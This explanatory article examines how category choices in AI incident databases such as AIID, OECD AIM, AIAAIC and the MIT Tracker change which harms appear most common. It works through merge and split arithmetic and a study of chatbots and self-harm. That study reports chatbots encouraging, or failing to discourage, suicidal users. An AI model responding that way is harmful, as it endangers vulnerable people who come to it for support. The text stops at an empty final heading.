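# How category boundaries in AI incident and risk databases shift apparent priorities

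## What the databases and trackers record

Several public databases collect reports of harm from artificial intelligence (AI), or published warnings about it, and sort them into categories such as fraud, discrimination or loss of privacy. Journalists, companies and governments often use the totals to judge which problems are most pressing. But the totals depend partly on where the category boundaries lie, and moving those boundaries can change which problem ranks first, even when the records stay the same.

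The AI Incident Database (AIID) is a public archive of cases in which AI systems reportedly caused harm. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) sorts the 148 incidents added to the archive between May and July 2026 into ten groups, placing each incident in only one.

| Group (shortened names) | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Scams, impersonation and fraud infrastructure | 27 |
| Political and civic influence operations | 25 |
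| Errors in legal, policy and news documents | 19 |
| Robots, vehicles and other physical systems | 18 |
| Synthetic sexual abuse | 12 |
| Privacy, identity and reputation | 12 |
| Chatbots and self-harm or violence | 11 |
| AI agents and cybersecurity | 11 |
| Public-sector power and civil rights | 8 |
| Employment, pricing and profiling | 5 |

The table lists 27 scams and 25 political incidents. Three more political incidents would put political influence first, and so would reclassifying a few existing records. Five of the scam records concern deepfakes (AI-made video, images or audio that imitate a real person) of present or former government leaders, among them Canada's Mark Carney and Ireland's Micheál Martin, who appear to promote investments or ask for money. Sorting by the person impersonated would move all five, leaving 30 political incidents and 22 scams. Three other scam records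 describe a network of disguised websites and two software platforms that scammers use. Putting this equipment in a separate category would leave 24 scams, one fewer than the political total. Atherton calls the groups editorial and warns against reading them as measures of how often each harm occurs.

### What one record stands for

Each record in an incident database covers one event. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) gives a working definition of an incident as an event in which someone alleges harm or near harm to people, property or the environment, and in which an AI system played a part. The AI Incident Database (AIID), run by the nonprofit Responsible AI Collaborative, takes news articles and other reports from the public. Editors review these reports and group those about the same event under one incident number.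 AIID held a little over 750 incidents at the time of the paper. By mid-November 2026 its newest entry was number 1828, though incident numbers are only a rough guide to the total.

Incident records can represent very different amounts of harm. In incidents 1477 and 1478, scammers sent two Florida households AI-made pictures of their missing dogs and asked for money for a vet. Incident 1824 covers a romance-scam ring in Taiwan that allegedly defrauded more than 20,000 people. A count of incidents gives the two dog scams together twice the weight of the ring.

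The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, builds its *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* (OECD AIM) from the news. *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* explains that a news service supplies clusters of articles about the same event, and large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, decide which clusters to include. Each included cluster is one record. In November 2026 OECD AIM held about 18,935 records, roughly ten times as many as AIID and about 4,000 more than in mid-May. Its developers report in *AI incidents analysis and trends* that policy makers and researchers around the world use it widely.

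AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies) is a manually curated repository. Its scope is wider than AIID's because it includes controversies as well as incidents, and covers ordinary algorithms as well as AI. Its definition of an incident also includes events that could have caused harm (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026, *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*).

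The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker* (the MIT Tracker) takes all its incidents from AIID. A language model reads the AIID reports and labels each incident by risk, cause and severity of harm. By late 2026 it had labelled 1,600 incidents. The 2026 World Disasters Report and *Time* have used the results, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026). Because the MIT Tracker relies on AIID, it has the same gaps, and a trend that appears in both is not confirmed by two independent sources.

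The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Risk Repository* (the MIT Repository) catalogues published risks rather than events. Researchers extracted more than 1,700 risks from 74 existing frameworks, and each record is a risk named in a document, with a link to the passage. The Initiative offers the catalogue to researchers, developers, auditors and policymakers as a common frame of reference. A category grows large when many authors write about it, whether or not the harm has ever happened. For instance, the catalogue has a category for the welfare of possibly sentient AI systems, although an incident database would probably have few or no events to record under it. The Repository's 1,700 risks are therefore not comparable to the Tracker's 1,600 reported events, even though the totals are close.

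Funding trackers count grants for AI safety work. Each record covers one award from a funder to a person or organisation, normally with a date, a sum and a short statement of purpose. Funders publish lists of their own grants, and outside analysts combine these lists and sort them by research topic so that donors and researchers can see which topics lack money. Topics can be ranked by number of grants or by total amount, and the two rankings can differ greatly because one very large grant can put a topic first by amount and near the bottom by number.

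### Where the collections came from

AIID opened around 2020. Its founders modelled it on the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures programme, which gives each known software flaw a public number so that everyone can refer to it in the same way. They wanted to make similar failures less likely to recur. An archive can serve that purpose if it covers many kinds of failure and makes them easy to find, even if it doesn't hold them in their true proportions. Most of the problems with rankings start when readers use the archive to judge how common each kind of failure is.

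The OECD's monitor entered its first phase in 2023, according to the OECD's *AI Incidents* page, and in May 2024 the organisation published formal definitions of its terms. The MIT Repository, a catalogue of anticipated risks, appeared in August 2024. The MIT Tracker later applied categories from the Repository to the incidents reported in AIID. Sidhu and colleagues list the mismatch between categories designed for future risks and records of past events among the field's open problems.

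### Incidents, hazards and labels

The OECD defines an *incident* as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads directly or indirectly to harm to health, critical infrastructure, legally protected rights, property, communities or the environment. A *hazard* is an event that could plausibly lead to an incident. OECD AIM has a record of each that it dates to 10 November 2026. The incident is the airline Qantas's announcement of 850 job cuts as it outsourced work and brought in more AI. The hazard is a prediction by the head of Germany's employment agency that AI would eliminate around 800,000 jobs over 15 years. A chart that mixes incidents and hazards counts the layoffs and the forecast as one record each. AIID's editors, by contrast, accept a near miss as an incident, such as an autonomous Uber car running a red light.

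A *taxonomy* is a set of categories with rules for assigning records to them. An invented case shows how much a record's category depends on these rules. Suppose a fraudster makes a deepfake of a well-known central banker recommending an investment platform and pays to run it as an advertisement. A retired teacher sends the platform €20,000 and never gets it back.

This event could count as misinformation because the video is false, as fraud because a person lost money to a trick, or as malicious use because the fraudster meant to do harm with an AI tool. All three labels are accurate, since they describe the content, the loss and the intention. The event could also count as misuse of a person's voice or likeness, because the banker is a victim too. The earlier *AI Incident Roundup* that Atherton posted in May 2026 has a group for such misuse and warns against treating every harm from AI-made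 media as "misinformation" or "fraud".

The existing collections would put the teacher's case in different places. In Atherton's groups, it would be a scam. The MIT taxonomy has 7 broad domains and 24 narrower subdomains. Its misinformation domain mainly covers systems that spread falsehoods inadvertently, so the case would go under Malicious Actors, in the subdomain for fraud and scams. A chart of the 7 domains would therefore group the case with cyberattacks and weapons, while a chart of the 24 subdomains would show it under fraud. OECD AIM's list of harm types includes neither fraud nor misinformation. When deepfaked influencers sold non-existent goods to shoppers in Serbia, the monitor classified the harm as Economic/Property, the same type it used for the Qantas job cuts.

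Whether a record can have more than one label matters as much as the names of the categories. In a *single-label* scheme, each record goes into exactly one category, so the totals add up to the number of records, and counting a disputed case as fraud keeps it out of the total for misinformation. In a *multi-label* scheme, a record goes into every category that fits, so the teacher's case could add one each to fraud, misinformation and malicious use. The totals then add up to more than the number of records. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Harm Taxonomy* is multi-label. It rates each incident on 13 types of harm, and the Initiative cautions that the counts overlap. A reader who assumes that the bars in a chart of these counts are percentages of all incidents that sum to 100 will misread it.

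Records that fit no other category go into a *residual category* such as "other", "none" or "out of scope". Most of the label lists that the OECD provides for searching the monitor, including those for industry, harm type and affected group, end in "Other". The case of a British fraudster who used ChatGPT to forge documents for a £154 million takeover bid is labelled "Other" under "business function". Headlines rarely mention residual categories, yet these can contain enough related records to form a leading category (the one with the most records) if someone named it. They also tend to grow as technology changes. Sidhu and colleagues observe that under a taxonomy of AI methods from before the transformer, the design behind today's language models, most incidents would now fall into "other".

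AIID hosts several taxonomies side by side on the assumption that reasonable people may classify the same incident differently. This is sensible for an archive, but it means that no one can identify the largest category of AI harm without specifying the taxonomy and rules used for the count.

### Four reasons why a count changes

Suppose a database shows twice as many deepfake scams this year as last. The increase may mean, as most people would assume, that criminals have become more active or more successful, so that any given person faces a greater risk.

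The number of incidents can also double with no change in the risk per use if *exposure*, the amount of opportunity for harm, doubles. If a robotaxi company runs twice as many cars on the same kinds of roads with the same crash rate, it will have about twice as many crashes. Incident databases seldom include the miles driven or messages sent, which a reader would need to work out a rate.

Differences in reporting also affect the counts. In Atherton's August table, 14 of the 25 political incidents concern Kosovo. Atherton searched the local press after coverage of AI-made media around an election there, then worked backward through earlier cases. Without those 14 records, the political group would fall from second place to a tie for sixth. The records are useful because few people outside Kosovo had noticed the events, but they reflect one editor's work over a spring and summer as much as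 they reflect what was happening in the world.

Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026), in *The Agent Incident Registry*, found the same effect in a catalogue of 487 disclosures about AI agents, systems that act through software tools. Actual harm occurred in 38 percent of the records. It occurred in only 5 of the 285 records that came from security researchers' demonstrations and responsible disclosures, but in 179 of the other 202, which were attacks in the wild and safety failures. More reports from security researchers would therefore lower the overall percentage without making any agent safer. *The Agent Incident Registry* treats the figure as a description of the collection, and the same caution applies to *AI Hacking Incidents*, a specialised tracker of cyberattacks. It lists 80 attacks for 2025 and 177 for 2026 up to 17 November, with a note that the counts show what people noticed and wrote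 up.

An OECD working paper, *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media*, sorts the monitor's records into 14 themes and tracks each theme's share of the coverage. Some themes' shares decline, but the number of events in those themes could have stayed steady or even risen if journalists wrote more about other themes.

Finally, a count can change because of how people file the records. Anyone can isolate this cause, unlike the others, by keeping the records fixed and changing the categories, so that any change in the ranking comes from the categories. For example, Atherton's May roundup listed failures of AI agents and cybersecurity incidents as separate groups, with 7 and 5 records, while the August roundup combined them into one group with 11. Combining the May groups the same way gives 12, so the count fell by one, and the share of new incidents fell from 11 percent to about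 7. A reader who looked only for agents in the two lists would instead see a rise from 7 to 11.

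## The arithmetic of splitting and merging categories

In a single-label scheme, a merged category has as many records as its parts combined. If 30 records concern fraud and 20 concern blackmail, a category that covers both has 50. Lambros and Wilson (2026), in *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)*, applied this rule to a ranked list of security risks in software built on large language models. The working group behind the list had merged four narrow risks into broader entries, so Lambros and Wilson added the incident rate of each narrow risk to the rate of the broader entry. They could add the rates because the models that sorted their 6,639 incidents had to assign each one to a single entry.

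In a multi-label scheme, adding the two counts would include any record with both labels twice. The merged category's size is instead the size of the union:

|A ∪ B| = |A| + |B| − |A ∩ B|

Here |A| and |B| are the numbers of records with each label, and |A ∩ B| is the number with both. The merged count is never smaller than the larger category or greater than the sum of the two.

*When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026) classifies responses to AI incidents and allows up to five labels per record. Incident investigation is the most common, with 399 records. Court and law enforcement interventions have 269, and regulatory, policy and legal mandates have 251. If these last two were merged into "action by public authorities", the new category could have anywhere from 269 to 520 records, because adding the two counts would count records with both labels twice. It would exceed 399 only if fewer than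 121 records have both. A single response could easily involve both a court and a regulator, so the published counts aren't enough to show which category would be largest.

*RiskNet* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) applied the MIT domains and subdomains to 54,386 incidents from the news and allowed more than one label per incident. The largest subdomain was lack of capability or robustness, with 19.78 percent, followed by cyberattacks and weapons with 18.16 percent and fraud with 11.75 percent. Cyberattacks and fraud both belong to the Malicious Actors domain. If the percentages are shares of incidents, these two subdomains together cover between 18.16 percent, if every fraud incident also has the cyberattack label, and 29.91 percent, if none does. Merged, they would overtake lack of capability unless at least about 86 percent of fraud incidents have both labels. But the paper heads the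 column only "Proportion", so the figures may be shares of all labels. In that case, the two subdomains have 29.91 percent of the labels, but the sum doesn't show how many incidents they cover.

### When a category stays first

Suppose a single-label database has N records, with n of them in its largest category. Merging all the other categories produces the largest possible rival, with N − n records. This rival overtakes the leading category if N − n > n, which happens when the leading category has less than half of the records. If the leading category has more than half, it stays first however the others are merged.

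When records can have more than one label, a category that covers more than half of them can still lose first place after a merger. Suppose 60 of 100 records are labelled "fraud", 50 of those also have another label, and the remaining 40 have only other labels. Merging all the other labels produces a category of 90 records, which puts fraud second. Fraud would stay first under every merger only if the records labelled fraud and nothing else (10 here) outnumbered the records without the fraud label (40).

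Unlike merging, splitting can displace the leading category no matter how large its share. Anyone can cut a category with 90 of 100 records into ten groups of 9, each smaller than a rival with 10, provided the records differ in some way that can define the groups. A larger lead only requires more pieces. If the leader has n records and the runner-up has m, the largest of k pieces has at least n/k records, so k must be greater than n/m for every piece to be smaller than the runner-up. A leader with at least twice as many records as the runner-up will therefore still be first or tied for first after any two-way split.

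### A worked example from the MIT Tracker

In an undated overview by the MIT AI Risk Initiative, Malicious Actors accounts for 426 incidents, or 35 percent of the MIT Tracker's total. AI System Safety, Failures and Limitations ("system safety" below) is second with 22 percent. These figures imply a total of about 1,217 incidents, with about 268 in system safety (258 to 278 allowing for rounding). According to Atherton, AIID added incidents 1153 to 1253 between August and October 2025, so the overview's data probably date from that autumn.

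Malicious Actors accounts for 35 percent of incidents, so merging enough of the other domains would create a larger category. But it accounted for 57 percent of the incidents reported in 2025, so no merger of other domains could have overtaken it for that year alone.

Of the 426 incidents, 329 are in one subdomain, "fraud, scams and targeted manipulation". Splitting the domain into its subdomains would leave fraud in first place, 61 incidents ahead of the whole system safety domain. Putting system safety first would require splitting the fraud subdomain itself so that its larger part had no more than 267 incidents, which means moving out at least 62 of the 329, or about 19 percent. Allowing for the rounding, that minimum is between 52 and 72.

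Such a split is easy to imagine because the subdomain combines different kinds of harm. The definition on the AI Incident Database covers the use of AI to gain a personal advantage over others, and its examples include plagiarism, impersonation for money and the creation of humiliating or sexual imagery. Atherton separates scams from synthetic sexual abuse in the May and August 2026 roundups, which together have 49 incidents of the first kind and 23 of the second. If the MIT subdomain had the same mix, it would split into about 224 incidents of fraud and 105 of sexual abuse, and system safety would lead with 268. These estimates are rough at best, because the roundups cover later additions to the archive and the MIT Tracker may file some sexual material under "exposure to toxic content", which belongs to another domain.

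Even if the estimate is right, it compares part of one domain with the whole of another, and splitting only one of them largely determines which ranks first. System safety is just as easy to divide. Almost all of it is in the subdomain "lack of capability or robustness", which covers any AI system that fails to perform reliably. A robotaxi that drives into floodwater and a hospital system that raises a false alarm could both be classified there. Separating vehicles from the rest might well put fraud back in front.

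Comparing subdomains with subdomains is fairer. The AI Incident Database has an older set of MIT classifications, covering 988 incidents, with counts at both levels. These classifications probably date from around April 2025, when *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) introduced the method.

| Category | Older counts (988 incidents) | Later snapshot (about 1,217) |
|---|---|---|
| Domain: Malicious Actors | 283 | 426 |
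| Domain: system safety | 261 | about 268 |
| Subdomain: fraud, scams and targeted manipulation | 193 | 329 |
| Subdomain: lack of capability or robustness | 253 | no more than about 268 |

In the older counts, the largest category depends on whether incidents are grouped by domain or subdomain. Malicious Actors is the largest domain, with 283 incidents to system safety's 261, but lack of capability is the largest subdomain, with 253 to fraud's 193. Someone looking at the domain chart would have worried most about criminals and propagandists, while someone looking at the subdomain chart of the same incidents would have worried most about unreliable systems. This happens because lack of capability accounts for 97 percent of system safety incidents, while fraud accounts for only 68 percent of those under Malicious Actors.

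By the later snapshot, fraud led at both levels, since it had more incidents than the entire system safety domain. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's current overview gives no counts, but it still ranks Malicious Actors first and system safety second, with fraud making up the "vast majority" of Malicious Actors incidents. Its timeline page reports that fraud's share of incidents rose every year from 2021 to 2025, while the share for lack of capability fell. Fraud very probably still leads in both charts.

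### Measures of diversity

A reader might prefer to ask how widely the incidents are spread across categories rather than which category is largest. Ecologists measure this kind of spread with the effective number of species in a community. It ranges from 1 to the number of species, according to *Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023). One version is 1 divided by the sum of the squared shares, so seven equal categories score 7.

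This measure also depends on the categories. Its maximum is the number of categories, which is 7 for the MIT domains and 24 for the subdomains. For the 988 older incidents, the effective number is about 4.5 by domain and between 6.4 and 7.2 by subdomain (a range because only the five largest subdomain counts are available). AI harm therefore looks considerably more varied when incidents are sorted by subdomain.

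*Entropy and Diversity* (2020) describes a community in which three species make up 10, 30 and 60 percent. New genetic evidence then leads biologists to reclassify the most common one as two species of 30 percent each. The effective number rises from about 2.2 to 3.6, although the community itself has not changed. Splitting a category also never lowers Shannon entropy, another common measure, because splitting a category with share p adds p times the entropy of the split, which is never negative.

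*Maximum Entropy* (2009) reproduces the axioms that the ecologist Evelyn Pielou proposed in 1969 for a measure of diversity. One axiom requires that if two communities each have equally common species, the one with an extra species scores higher. This makes sense when biologists have good evidence that two species are distinct, but less sense for incident categories, which an editor can divide quickly.

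A possible correction is to account for how similar the categories are. In the example from *Entropy and Diversity*, the result changes only a little if the two new species count as very similar, and not at all if they count as identical. Someone would still have to decide how similar a romance scam is to a fake investment advertisement, so the correction replaces judgments about where to draw boundaries with judgments about how to score similarity.

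### Ranking by severity

Splitting a category can affect rankings by severity and rankings by number in opposite ways. The MIT Tracker rates harm from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic). Suppose a database has 100 fraud incidents, of which 90 are minor scams rated 2 and 10 are the work of large fraud rings and rated 5. It also has 65 vehicle crashes, all rated 3.

| Category | Incidents | Total severity | Average severity |
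|---|---|---|---|
| All fraud | 100 | 230 | 2.3 |
| Minor scams only | 90 | 180 | 2.0 |
| Fraud rings only | 10 | 50 | 5.0 |
| Vehicle crashes | 65 | 195 | 3.0 |

With fraud in one category, it leads by number and by total severity, and crashes lead on average severity. After the split, minor scams lead by number, crashes lead by total severity and fraud rings have the highest average. Totals add up in the same way as counts, so splitting a category can only lower them. The average for a merged category lies between the averages of its parts, so splitting gives one part a higher average unless the parts are equal. Someone who wanted to push fraud up the list would therefore merge categories when ranking by number and split them when ranking by average. (Adding severity ratings is questionable anyway, because it treats five negligible harms as equal to one catastrophe.)

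A category's growth rate behaves like an average of the growth rates of its subcategories. *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms* (Booth, 2026), a *Time* article based on the MIT Tracker, reported that incidents involving malicious actors had risen eightfold since 2022, more than any other domain. At least one kind of incident within that domain must have grown eightfold or more, and listing it separately could produce a more striking headline.

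The MIT Tracker also charts subdomains using only incidents with severe or catastrophic harm. This chart still counts incidents, so the sum rule applies. But it contains fewer of them, so moving a handful may change the order of the subdomains.

### Are some groupings better than others?

A fair objection is that nobody draws categories completely at will. Splitting fraud cases by the first letter of the victim's surname could push fraud out of first place, but no one would take the result seriously, because the letter has nothing to do with how the fraud happened or how to prevent it. On this view, good categories follow real differences in cause or remedy, so far fewer regroupings matter than are arithmetically possible.

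The objection is correct but limited. It supports separating sexual imagery from financial fraud, for instance, because a bank can delay a suspicious payment, but that does not help a student whose classmates are sharing a fake nude picture of her. Atherton gave a similar reason for separating AI agents from cybersecurity in the May roundup. The AI agents group was for ordinary failures in delegated work, and the cybersecurity group was for hostile or unauthorised use.

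However, more than one sensible grouping usually remains. People make deepfake investment advertisements and deepfake campaign videos for different reasons, and a rule about payments would affect only the advertisements, but a rule about video generators would affect both. There is also a good case for merging system safety with misinformation in the older MIT counts, since both domains mostly concern unintended failures. The merged category would have 370 incidents, against 283 for Malicious Actors. In the later snapshot, it would probably have fallen short of Malicious Actors. It would have needed at least 159 misinformation incidents, 50 more than in the older counts, and Booth reported that such incidents became less frequent in 2025. The lead of Malicious Actors had become harder to overturn by reasonable regrouping, which is better evidence of its priority than its rank alone.

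In *Categorizing Risks for Risk Ranking*, Morgan, Florig and colleagues (2000) accept that any practical ranking must group hazards into a manageable number of categories. They argue that defining the categories involves value choices that can have important effects on the ranking, and they recommend considering several schemes and drawing on each.

Health statisticians face the same difficulty with causes of death. *Leading causes of death in England and Wales* (Griffiths, Rooney and Brock, 2005) compared four versions of one list and found that the leading cause depended on how common diseases and external causes, such as accidents, were grouped. In the United States, the CDC's *Cause-of-death ranking* follows fixed rules. If the agency ranks a subtotal such as all cancers, it does not rank the individual cancers, and it leaves out categories that begin with "Other". These rules prevent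 a category from being ranked against its own parts and make lists easier to compare from year to year. They don't make the list neutral, because the agency ranks cancer as a whole but not "major cardiovascular diseases", which it treats as a heading.

Even if every label is correct, arithmetic only shows how many records a regrouping would have to move, not whether sexual imagery belongs with fraud. The right grouping depends on what the ranking is for. A bank planning its payment checks has good reason to count financial fraud alone, while a legislator drafting a law on deepfakes may want scams, sexual images and political fakes in one total.

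## How the main collections decide what to count and where to file it

A bank and a legislator who agreed on every category could still get different totals from different databases. Before sorting records, each database's maintainers must decide which events to include and whether related events make one record or several. The databases also sort events by different features, such as cause or type of harm. Their written rules, or codebooks, can therefore produce different rankings even when every coder follows them correctly.

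### Which events get in

*Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) sets out a five-part test for including an event in the database (AIID). A source must describe a specific event, identify an AI system, show that the system helped cause the event, show harm or near harm, and provide adequate evidence. To judge causation, editors ask whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the system. Even a small harm, such as a court filing that someone had to correct, may qualify, but a chatbot outage that merely annoyed users does not.

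AIID counts an event as a near harm only if something outside the system prevented the harm. It can record a case where a robot moves dangerously until a worker cuts the power, but it usually leaves out a case where the robot detects its own fault and shuts down. A company that installs an automatic shut-off may therefore lower the total of harms and near harms. If its workers instead learn to react faster, some harms become near harms and the total stays the same.

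AIID files warnings, laboratory demonstrations and general studies of a problem as "issues", separate from incidents and without an incident number. OECD AIM has a similar category, hazards, but lists them alongside incidents. When *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) compared the two databases, OECD AIM had 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards, so filtering out the hazards would have removed 37 percent of its records.

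Press coverage can affect whether OECD AIM records an event as an incident or a hazard. According to the OECD, a language model first labels the event from a summary, then labels each news article separately, and the record takes the most common label among the articles. If the model labels an event an incident but labels two of its three articles as hazards, AIM records the event as a hazard.

AIAAIC has the widest entry rule. Under the definition quoted by Sidhu and colleagues, an incident can be any sudden loss, disruption or crisis that becomes public and that caused or could have caused harm. AIAAIC also records "issues", and its entries include job losses, environmental damage and misleading marketing.

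| | AIID | OECD AIM | AIAAIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near misses | Yes, if something outside the system prevented the harm | Yes, as hazards | Yes |
| Hazards | Separately, as "issues" | Yes, with their own label | Yes |
| Controversies | Only with a specific harm or near harm | Only if they fit the definition of an incident or hazard | Yes |
| Harm from building AI | Only if an AI system itself helped cause it | Yes, under the written definition | Yes |
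| One record | One event or connected episode | One group of news articles about an event | One incident or issue |
| Who finds and admits records | Contributors submit, editors review | News service and language models | Human curators |

A stricter entry rule can change a ranking because it removes a larger share of some categories than of others. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, classified part of the AI Incident Database (AIID) using its own narrower definition of AI harm. AIID's *CSETv1 Charts* show the number of incidents in each economic sector, both for everything CSET's annotators examined and for only the incidents that met the definition.

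Information and communication is the largest sector in both lists, with 82 incidents in the first and 59 in the second. Arts, entertainment and recreation ranks second in the first list, with 35 incidents to transport's 28, but falls behind transport in the second, with 19 to 21. The second list's stricter definition removed nearly half of the arts incidents but only a quarter of those in transport.

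*Adding Structure to AI Harm* (Hoffmann and Frase, 2023) describes an incident that shows why entertainment cases are hard to judge. A Scottish football club used an AI camera to follow the ball, but during one match it kept following a referee's bald head instead. Some people would call this an inconvenience, while others might say that the referee or the fans suffered distress. A database whose definition of harm includes distress would then have to count it.

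CSET's first attempt at classification, begun in 2021, shows how many records can depend on such judgments. According to the AI Incident Database's *CSETv0* page, 41 of the 100 incidents had caused harm and 15 were near misses. The annotators could not tell whether the other 44 had caused harm.

### The dispute over data centres and copyright

Agarwal and Nene (2025), in *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure*, object to three AIAAIC entries. One concerns smog from gas turbines at a data centre owned by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, and another concerns industrial waste from Microsoft's Mekaguda data centre. Agarwal and Nene argue that neither is an AI incident, in the first case because the smog did not result from any AI application. The third entry is a lawsuit that accuses OpenAI and Microsoft of infringing copyright when they trained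 their models. Agarwal and Nene write only that this case may not fit the OECD's definition.

AIID would probably exclude the pollution from xAI's gas turbines, because its editors require the AI system itself to have helped cause the harm. An AI company's involvement is not enough, and the turbines would produce the same smog whatever their electricity was used for.

The OECD's definition gives them less support, because it also counts harm that comes from *developing* an AI system. Its list of harms includes environmental damage and breaches of intellectual property law. Training is part of development, so a copyright violation during training would appear to qualify. Pollution from a data centre that a company built to train its models arguably qualifies too, as an indirect result of development.

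If AIAAIC removed the two pollution cases, its environmental harm category would shrink. Removing the lawsuit would reduce the totals for copyright disputes and probably for legal harm. Removing only these three entries would make little difference to a collection that had 1,009 incidents and 411 issues in September 2024, but a consistent rule would also remove every similar entry. Agarwal and Nene do not estimate how many there are. The environmental category could lose most of its records, since much of the environmental damage people attribute to AI comes from building and powering data centres.

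The MIT taxonomy would probably put all three cases in the same domain, Socioeconomic and Environmental Harms. One of that domain's subdomains covers pollution and energy use from developing and running AI, and another covers AI that reproduces human creative work. The domain is already small in AIID. The five largest domains on the database's *MIT* page account for 948 of the 988 incidents, which leaves no more than 40 for this domain and Human-Computer Interaction together. AIID's causation rule may be one reason. The low count is not good evidence that AI does little environmental harm, because the collection excludes many of the most likely examples.

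Agarwal and Nene have a good reason to prefer a narrow rule. They want a database that would help operators of telecoms and energy networks prevent AI failures, and a record of turbine smog would not help with that. Their proposed taxonomy still includes environmental harm, with increased emissions as an example. But someone studying the AI industry's overall effect on society would need the entries Agarwal and Nene want to remove.

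### When one record covers many cases

AIID gives each event one incident number, so it normally files a later lawsuit or official investigation as another report on the same incident. If a robotaxi blocks an ambulance and a regulator investigates, AIID counts one incident, however many articles follow.

Coordinated campaigns are harder to count. The editors can treat one as a single incident if the same people used the same tools for a shared purpose. They usually prefer separate incidents when the victims, dates or countries differ and each case has its own evidence. They can also record both the campaign and some of its events. Atherton and McGregor warn against creating a separate incident for every post or target just to increase the number of records.

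This choice could have changed the ranking in Atherton's August roundup, where 14 of the 25 political incidents concerned Kosovo. If all 14 had come from one coordinated campaign, the editors could have recorded them as a single incident. The political group would then have had 12 incidents and tied for fourth place instead of coming second.

A different problem arises when an AI system fails many people in the same way. Paeth and colleagues give the example of a translation system that repeats the same gender bias across users. AIID classifies such repeats as *variants*, which are separate events involving the same system, similar causes and similar harm. But a chatbot with millions of users may make the same kind of mistake thousands of times, too many for editors to record individually.

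In OECD AIM, by contrast, one event can produce several records. Its software adds articles to an event for four days, and the OECD acknowledges that later articles are likely to become separate events. The software also compares each new event with the ten most similar existing ones, and a language model decides whether to combine them. Even so, a death that leads to a lawsuit six months later and a settlement the following year could appear three times.

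Mengesha and colleagues tested both databases on a single question about chatbots and self-harm. They use a format called SORT, adapted from one that medical researchers use to make clinical questions precise. It specifies a *subject*, an *opportunity* for harm, a *risk event* and a *timeframe*. An analyst who asks only whether chatbots are becoming more dangerous could count deaths, lawsuits or bad answers, but an analyst using SORT has to choose one of these in advance.

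The study compared conversations between people in the United States and AI chatbots in 2024 and 2025. It defined an opportunity as a user seeking support about suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and a risk event as a chatbot encouraging these or failing to discourage them. The study therefore counts such a response as a "harm" whether or not the person was injured afterwards.

| What the researchers counted | 2024 | 2025 | Growth |
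|---|---|---|---|
| Matching AIID records | 2 | 12 | 6 times |
| Harms described in those records | 2 | 10,014 to 110,025 | about 5,000 to 55,000 times |
| Matching OECD AIM records | 8 | 77 | nearly 10 times |
| Individual cases in those records | 1 | 3 | 3 times |
| Estimated harmful conversations | 2.4 million | 4 million | 1.7 times |
| Estimated conversations about self-harm | 4 million | 12 million | 3 times |

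A language model searched AIID for matches and estimated how many harms each record described. A check against human assessors covered only two questions, too few to establish the model's accuracy. Both 2024 records concerned a single suicide. Of the 12 records for 2025, six covered individual cases of suicide, self-harm or suicidal thoughts, three reported safety tests in which chatbots gave harmful answers, and three summarised many cases. Those last three were a warning from the American Psychological Association about chatbots on Character.AI, a statement from OpenAI about how many of its users showed signs of suicidal thoughts, and a study of chatbot characters that promoted harm.

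OpenAI's statement and the study of chatbot characters account for nearly all of the increase from 2 harms to at least 10,014. Each counts as one record, the same as one person's death, but they add so many harms that the individual deaths barely affect the total number of harms.

The researchers found 8 matching records in OECD AIM for 2024 and 77 for 2025. After they removed duplicates and general stories about the problem, one individual case remained for 2024 and three for 2025, in which they counted four harms. Judged by the matches alone, cases would have appeared to increase nearly tenfold.

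Applying the same standard to AIID leaves two individual cases in 2024 and six in 2025. Both databases then show a threefold increase, although the number of records rose sixfold in one and almost tenfold in the other. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the counts are tiny and the two databases probably draw on many of the same news stories.

Mengesha and colleagues then estimated the number of harmful conversations without relying on the databases. They estimated that about 34 million people in the United States used chatbots each week in January 2024, and 243 million in December 2025. OpenAI had reported that around 0.15 percent of its weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. They applied this percentage to all chatbots and got about 4 million conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025.

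They also used OpenAI's data to estimate how often its default model responded badly to such conversations: about 60 percent of the time until July 2025, 20 percent in August and September, and 8 percent for the rest of the year. Multiplying the two estimates gave 2.4 million harmful conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025. Harmful conversations rose about 1.7-fold while exposure tripled, so the share that were harmful fell from about 60 to 33 percent.

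The researchers call this pattern "mitigating", meaning that more people are exposed but each exposure is less harmful. They gave that conclusion a probability of 59 percent. They gave a 32 percent probability that the evidence was too uncertain to classify and a 10 percent probability that harm per conversation had risen.

These estimates depend heavily on OpenAI. Because the 0.15 percent never changes, the threefold rise in exposure reflects only the growth in users. The improvement per conversation comes entirely from OpenAI's evaluation of its own models, which the researchers applied to every other chatbot. They acknowledge this could hide differences between services. Many of the best-known cases involve teenagers, who often use chatbots that play characters, and those chatbots may not have improved in the same way.

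Still, the exercise shows that a count of incidents can reveal little about the risk of a single conversation. It also suggests that the databases miss almost all the events covered by the SORT question. News reports usually cover a conversation about self-harm only after someone has died or sued, but the researchers estimated that millions of such conversations went wrong.

The same method could not show whether deepfake scams were becoming more or less harmful relative to exposure, because criminals do not disclose how many people they target and failed attempts often go unreported. The fraud category, the largest in the MIT Tracker's count, therefore has no reliable measure of exposure.

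### What the labels describe

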